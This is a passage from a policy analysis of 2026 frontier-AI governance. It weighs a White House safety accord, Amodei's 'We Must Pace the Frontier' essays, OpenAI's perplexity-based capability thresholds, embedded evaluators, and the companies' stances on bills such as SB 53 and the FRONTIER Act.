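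The argument also applies to the safety frameworks, which have been public promises since 2023. If Cato is right, a company that advertised its framework and ignored it was already taking a legal risk. California's attorney general is testing a similar idea against OpenAI under the state's general business conduct laws. But a law against deception can't easily stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February, and it does nothing about a developer that never made one. Cato raises the second problem too, since the companies leading the field in a few years may not be the ones that signed.

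Cato is also worried about too much enforcement. The accord doesn't define the government's powers or specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Officials could therefore give little justification for punishing a company they disliked, or leave a favoured one alone. Either way, the strength of the accord depends on the administration in office.

### Amodei's first essay and the charge of forestalling

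On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two weeks before the accord, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, warned that its proposals could be "an effort to preempt government regulation" as pressure for rules grew in Congress and among the public.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Governments and companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The agreements could start with a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons, and might eventually include a limit on how fast AI systems improve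 themselves. Amodei thought a full pause would be the hardest agreement to reach.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

Ramos welcomed the call to slow down but objected to companies running the process. She asked who would select the evaluators, and whether an industry body should make decisions that affect everyone. She wanted governments to call the slowdown and set up an independent institution with its own experts. Through an executive order, the government had already asked companies to give it access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Ramos argued that assessing models so quickly would take far more expertise than the public sector had.

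Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, made a related objection to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules with an exemption from antitrust law. He competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. But companies may need some exemption to agree on a pause, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before improving safety. This is true of a pause by one company, but not of the coordinated slowdown that Amodei considered necessary.

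Ramos and Cato could both be right. The FTC might make companies keep the accord, and the accord might still reduce the demand for a stricter law, as in Maxwell and colleagues' economic model. Enforcement would make companies more likely to actually reduce the danger, but the public might still have been safer with the law.

Ramos's charge has two problems. Amodei asked for government regulation in the essay she criticised, which is hard to reconcile with trying to prevent it. And by her own account, Trump rejected the need for regulation within hours of the companies' call, so a strict federal law was probably not close to passing. A sceptic could reply that companies risk little by asking for a law the president is likely to block. The evidence that the accord forestalled regulation would be clearer if officials or legislators cited it as a reason to reject a bill.

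### The second essay and OpenAI's proposal

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave an early outline of legislation based on five principles. The table compares the principles with what already existed.

| Amodei's principle | Closest existing rule or promise |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice |
| Testing and auditing | Illinois's annual audits from 2028, and the auditors in the White House accord |
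| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises of September |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Conditional promises in the two companies' own policies |
| Pacing the frontier of AI | Pauses that individual companies chose |

The first three would mostly turn existing practices into national law. The fourth would require more. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better versions of themselves, and a legal limit on it would need a common measure of speed, which the companies don't have. Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling of the usual rate of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for a Critical model is whether it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. A legislature that chose OpenAI's figure would allow much faster progress than one that chose Anthropic's.

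Amodei again presented voluntary action as preparation for law. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and he said its recent steps demonstrated that it believed in the principles. He expects such practices to spread because companies compete for staff and customers. For example, when a recruit has chosen Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. But a practice that delays a company's progress by months is much less likely to spread this way than one that requires a few desks and laptops.

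From the start, he also ruled out stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead. He wrote, though, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. People who wanted a moratorium in 2023 could fairly say that a company was still deciding which laws were realistic.

Hours after Amodei's proposals appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human abilities, and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. This applies the kind of if-then commitment ARC Evals had proposed to the whole industry. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, the more careful companies fall behind. NDTV Profit's *Sam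 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its own September pause, which it said had come at a "real competitive cost".

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A model that on average gives the correct next word a 1 in 9 chance has a perplexity of 9, and a lower score is better. But models process text in pieces that are often shorter than a word, and how text is divided varies by company. If every word consists of two pieces and the model gives each correct piece a 1 in 3 chance, its perplexity is 9 per word but 3 per piece for the same predictions.

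According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI published because it calculated them with internal code. A regulator could solve part of the problem by requiring a common text and method.

The larger omission is enforcement. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The 2023 ARC Evals proposal had at least raised the question of verification.

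### What the companies did about actual bills

A company's general call for regulation is weak evidence, because the company can still oppose every bill. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had already argued that major choices about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. It listed the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House among the building blocks for federal rules, which is the testbed argument. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI was therefore also trying to influence rules that were already under discussion.

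OpenAI's support for a specific bill is more informative. On 15 September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing Politico). In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53. This is a clear change from 2025, when it proposed voluntary federal partnerships in place of state rules.

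But only days before it backed the bill, OpenAI had promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic had done much the same when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Both companies were helping to make a voluntary practice compulsory for their competitors, as Hubinger had hoped, but neither was accepting a large new restriction on itself. The speed limits in Amodei's outline could be such a restriction, but he had published principles rather than a bill that set a figure and a penalty.

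Embedded evaluators would also need some power over the companies they observe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted common measurement standards, a way to report failed safety checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems. She warned that evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without these.
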